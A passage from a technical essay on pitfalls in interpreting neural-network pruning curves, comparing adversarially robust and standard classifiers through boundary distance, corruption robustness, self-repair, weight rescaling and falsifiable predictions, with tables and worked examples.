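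These results suggest that a gap between pruning curves could also come from a difference in how many images lie close to each network's decision boundary. Suppose pruning shifts both networks' boundaries by the same distance, and each network then misclassifies every image within that distance that it had classified correctly. If 4% of images are that close to one network's boundary and 12% are that close to the other's, the second network loses three times as much accuracy.

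Pruning is most likely to reduce robust accuracy on images whose distance from the decision boundary is just above the attack budget. An image 8.5/255 from the boundary counts as robust at a budget of 8/255, but not if pruning moves the boundary 1/255 closer. A robust network with many such images would lose robust accuracy quickly, however it is organized internally. Comparing the two kinds of network on images at similar distances from the boundary would show how much of the gap between them this explains.

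### Losses that test accuracy does not show

Two networks can tolerate pruning equally well on ordinary test images but differ on harder ones. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) measured each network's prune potential, the largest share of weights they could delete, with retraining, before the error rose by more than 0.5 points. They measured it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and on images with corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and changes in contrast. The table shows the results for magnitude pruning.

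| Network | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| VGG16 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| WRN16-8 | 98.0% | 95.7% |

On ordinary images, VGG16 and WRN16-8, a wide residual network, both need only 2% of their weights. On corrupted images, VGG16 needs 19.1% and WRN16-8 only 4.3%. Testing only on ordinary images would have made their spare capacity look equal. Both networks had standard training, so networks can differ greatly in how pruning affects their performance on harder images without any adversarial training.

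The choice of scale also matters. Networks already make more mistakes on corrupted images, so half a point is a smaller relative change in error on those images.

Much of the gap closed when Liebenwein and colleagues included some of the corruptions in training and retraining. The ResNet20's prune potential was then around 85% on ordinary images and, on average, close to that on the corruptions left out. The pruned network had enough weights to handle both kinds of image, but ordinary retraining had not adjusted them to do so. A robust network that loses its robustness after pruning may likewise have enough weights but need different retraining.

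### Whether a network had to learn what it uses

If deleting a group of units ruins a network's accuracy, the trained network depends on those units, but it may not have had to learn to use them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out that the other parts of the network developed while those units were present. Training without them might have led to a different solution that worked just as well.

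Their own experiments demonstrate the difference. Many units in image classifiers respond mainly to one class, and researchers had disagreed about whether this selectivity is useful. Leavitt and Morcos measured it with

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where μ_max is a unit's average activity for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average for the others. A unit with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 has a selectivity of 0.8. Instead of deleting selective units, they added a penalty on selectivity to the training loss. In ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, average selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of only about 2%. In ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Networks normally learn selective units, but they don't need them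 to classify well.

The same approach could test whether a property of robust networks is necessary for robustness. If robust networks have fewer features in a layer, one could add a penalty during adversarial training that keeps the number high. If the network is still robust, the lower number is a by-product of ordinary adversarial training. Barsbey and colleagues ran this type of experiment on concentrated weights, changing the arrangement of weights during adversarial training and then measuring robustness.

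Testing only the part of a network that pruning keeps also gives limited evidence. A small sub-network may perform the task by itself, but large random networks also contain such sub-networks, so their existence alone is weak evidence about what training produced.

### When other parts hide the damage

When several units hold the same information, deleting one of them can make an important function look unimportant. Deleting units in groups helps, as long as a group includes all the copies.

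Even parts of a network that normally do something else can hide the damage from pruning. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was disabled, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so it does not require training with missing parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads, although the compensation was imperfect and varied between heads.

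When a network compensates for a deleted component, a backup may have switched on, or a later component that normally opposes the deleted one may have reduced its opposing effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) discusses the second possibility. A single deletion can't show which of these happened.

Suppose a head adds 2 points to the score of the right answer, but deleting it lowers the score by only 1 point. A later component might always subtract half of what the head adds, so deleting the head removes both effects. Or a backup might add 1 point, but only when the head's output is zero. Halving the head's output would distinguish these explanations. The score would fall by 0.5 points in the first case and by 1 point in the second, because the backup would stay off. Weakening weights gradually instead of deleting them could therefore reveal more about a network than an ordinary pruning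 curve.

Adversarial training rewards a stable output when the input changes, so it might also teach later layers to compensate for changes in earlier ones. If it does, pruning would make robust networks seem to depend less on each deleted part than they really do. Robust networks are fragile to random weight faults, which gives no sign of strong compensation, but they might still compensate for the loss of a whole head or layer.

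Fine-tuning is a stronger form of repair, so accuracy afterwards is weak evidence of what the original network used. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, pruned units from the last block of DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with 84.62% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With 75% of these units removed and ten passes of fine-tuning, random pruning gave 85.30%, the highest accuracy of the six methods at this pruning level. Each result comes from a single run, so the exact ranking means little, but choosing the units carefully had no clear advantage.

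### The same function with different weights

Weight size itself can produce a difference in pruning curves. Take a small network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two hidden units:

$$f(a,b)=1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2a)+0.5\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(0.4b)$$

Because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, multiplying a unit's incoming weight by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Dividing its outgoing weight by 10 cancels this exactly. Rescaling the second unit in this way gives

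$$f(a,b)=1\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(2a)+0.05\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(4b)$$

Both networks give the same output for every input. With *a* = *b* = 1, for example, both output 2.2. They therefore have the same clean accuracy, and the same robust accuracy under every attack budget.

Magnitude pruning at 50% deletes the weights 0.4 and 0.5 from the first network, which removes only the weaker unit and lowers the output to 2.0. In the second network, it deletes the smallest weights, 0.05 and 1. These are the two units' outgoing weights, so the output falls to zero. Pruning half of each layer separately also disconnects both units, because it deletes the 2 from the first layer and the 0.05 from the second.

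Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, tried this on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They multiplied channels by 1, 128 or 4,096, chosen at random, and compensated in the next layers so that the network still computed the same function. Then they deleted the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, and retrained. The table shows the final accuracy (%).

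| Weights deleted | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 69.0 | 68.7 |
| 40% | 68.8 | 63.1 |
| 60% | 68.2 | 57.5 |
| 80% | 66.5 | 15.8 |

The reset gave both versions the same early weights, so the difference comes from which weights were deleted. The scaling factors were deliberately extreme, and there is no reason to think adversarial training changes weights this much. But the result shows that a very large gap between pruning curves can arise without any difference in function.

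Asiaee tested how much rescaling changes the selection of whole units. In a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network, he rescaled 256 units by random factors between 0.01 and 100 and kept the 128 that ranked highest by magnitude. The units kept before and after rescaling overlapped by 0.359, where 1 means identical selections, compared with 0.333 for two random selections. With milder factors, between 0.1 and 10, the overlap was only 0.378.

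Rescaling can also affect retraining. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that rescaling changes how fast a unit's incoming and outgoing weights learn relative to each other. In the small example, the gradient for the second unit's incoming weight is proportional to its outgoing weight, so rescaling makes that gradient ten times smaller. It also makes the incoming weight ten times larger, so the weight's relative change is a hundred times slower under the same error signal.

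One remedy is to rank weights by a measure that rescaling does not affect. Gonon and colleagues multiply the absolute weights along each path from input to output, then score each weight by the sum of these products over all paths through it. In the small example, both weights of the first unit score 2 and both of the second score 0.2, before and after rescaling. On the ResNet-18, pruning by this score gave 66.0% accuracy at 80% sparsity with or without rescaling, almost the same as magnitude pruning without rescaling.

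If a gap between robust and standard networks appears under magnitude pruning but not under a rule that does not rank weights by size, weight scale is the likely cause. HYDRA does not fully remove the influence of scale, because its starting scores also depend on weight size.

### Predictions that could rule out a difference in kind

A gap that remains after all these controls would show that adversarial training changes how a network responds to pruning, but the change could still be one of degree rather than kind. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos recommend replacing vague claims with rival hypotheses that predict different results.

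If robust and standard networks differ only in degree, a standard network should be able to match a robust network's pruning curve when it is made narrower or its task is made harder. Networks trained with small perturbation budgets should also fill the gap between the two groups. If the networks differ in kind, neither should happen, even after a wide search for intermediate cases.

The fewer networks an experiment tests, the less firmly it can rule out exceptions. Elimadi's seven robust models all needed the same number of edges to reach 95% faithfulness. Even if they had been independent samples, this result would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to about a third of such models needing a different number. Lowering that limit to 5% would require 59 independent networks without an exception, and they would have to cover the architectures and datasets to which the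 claim applies.
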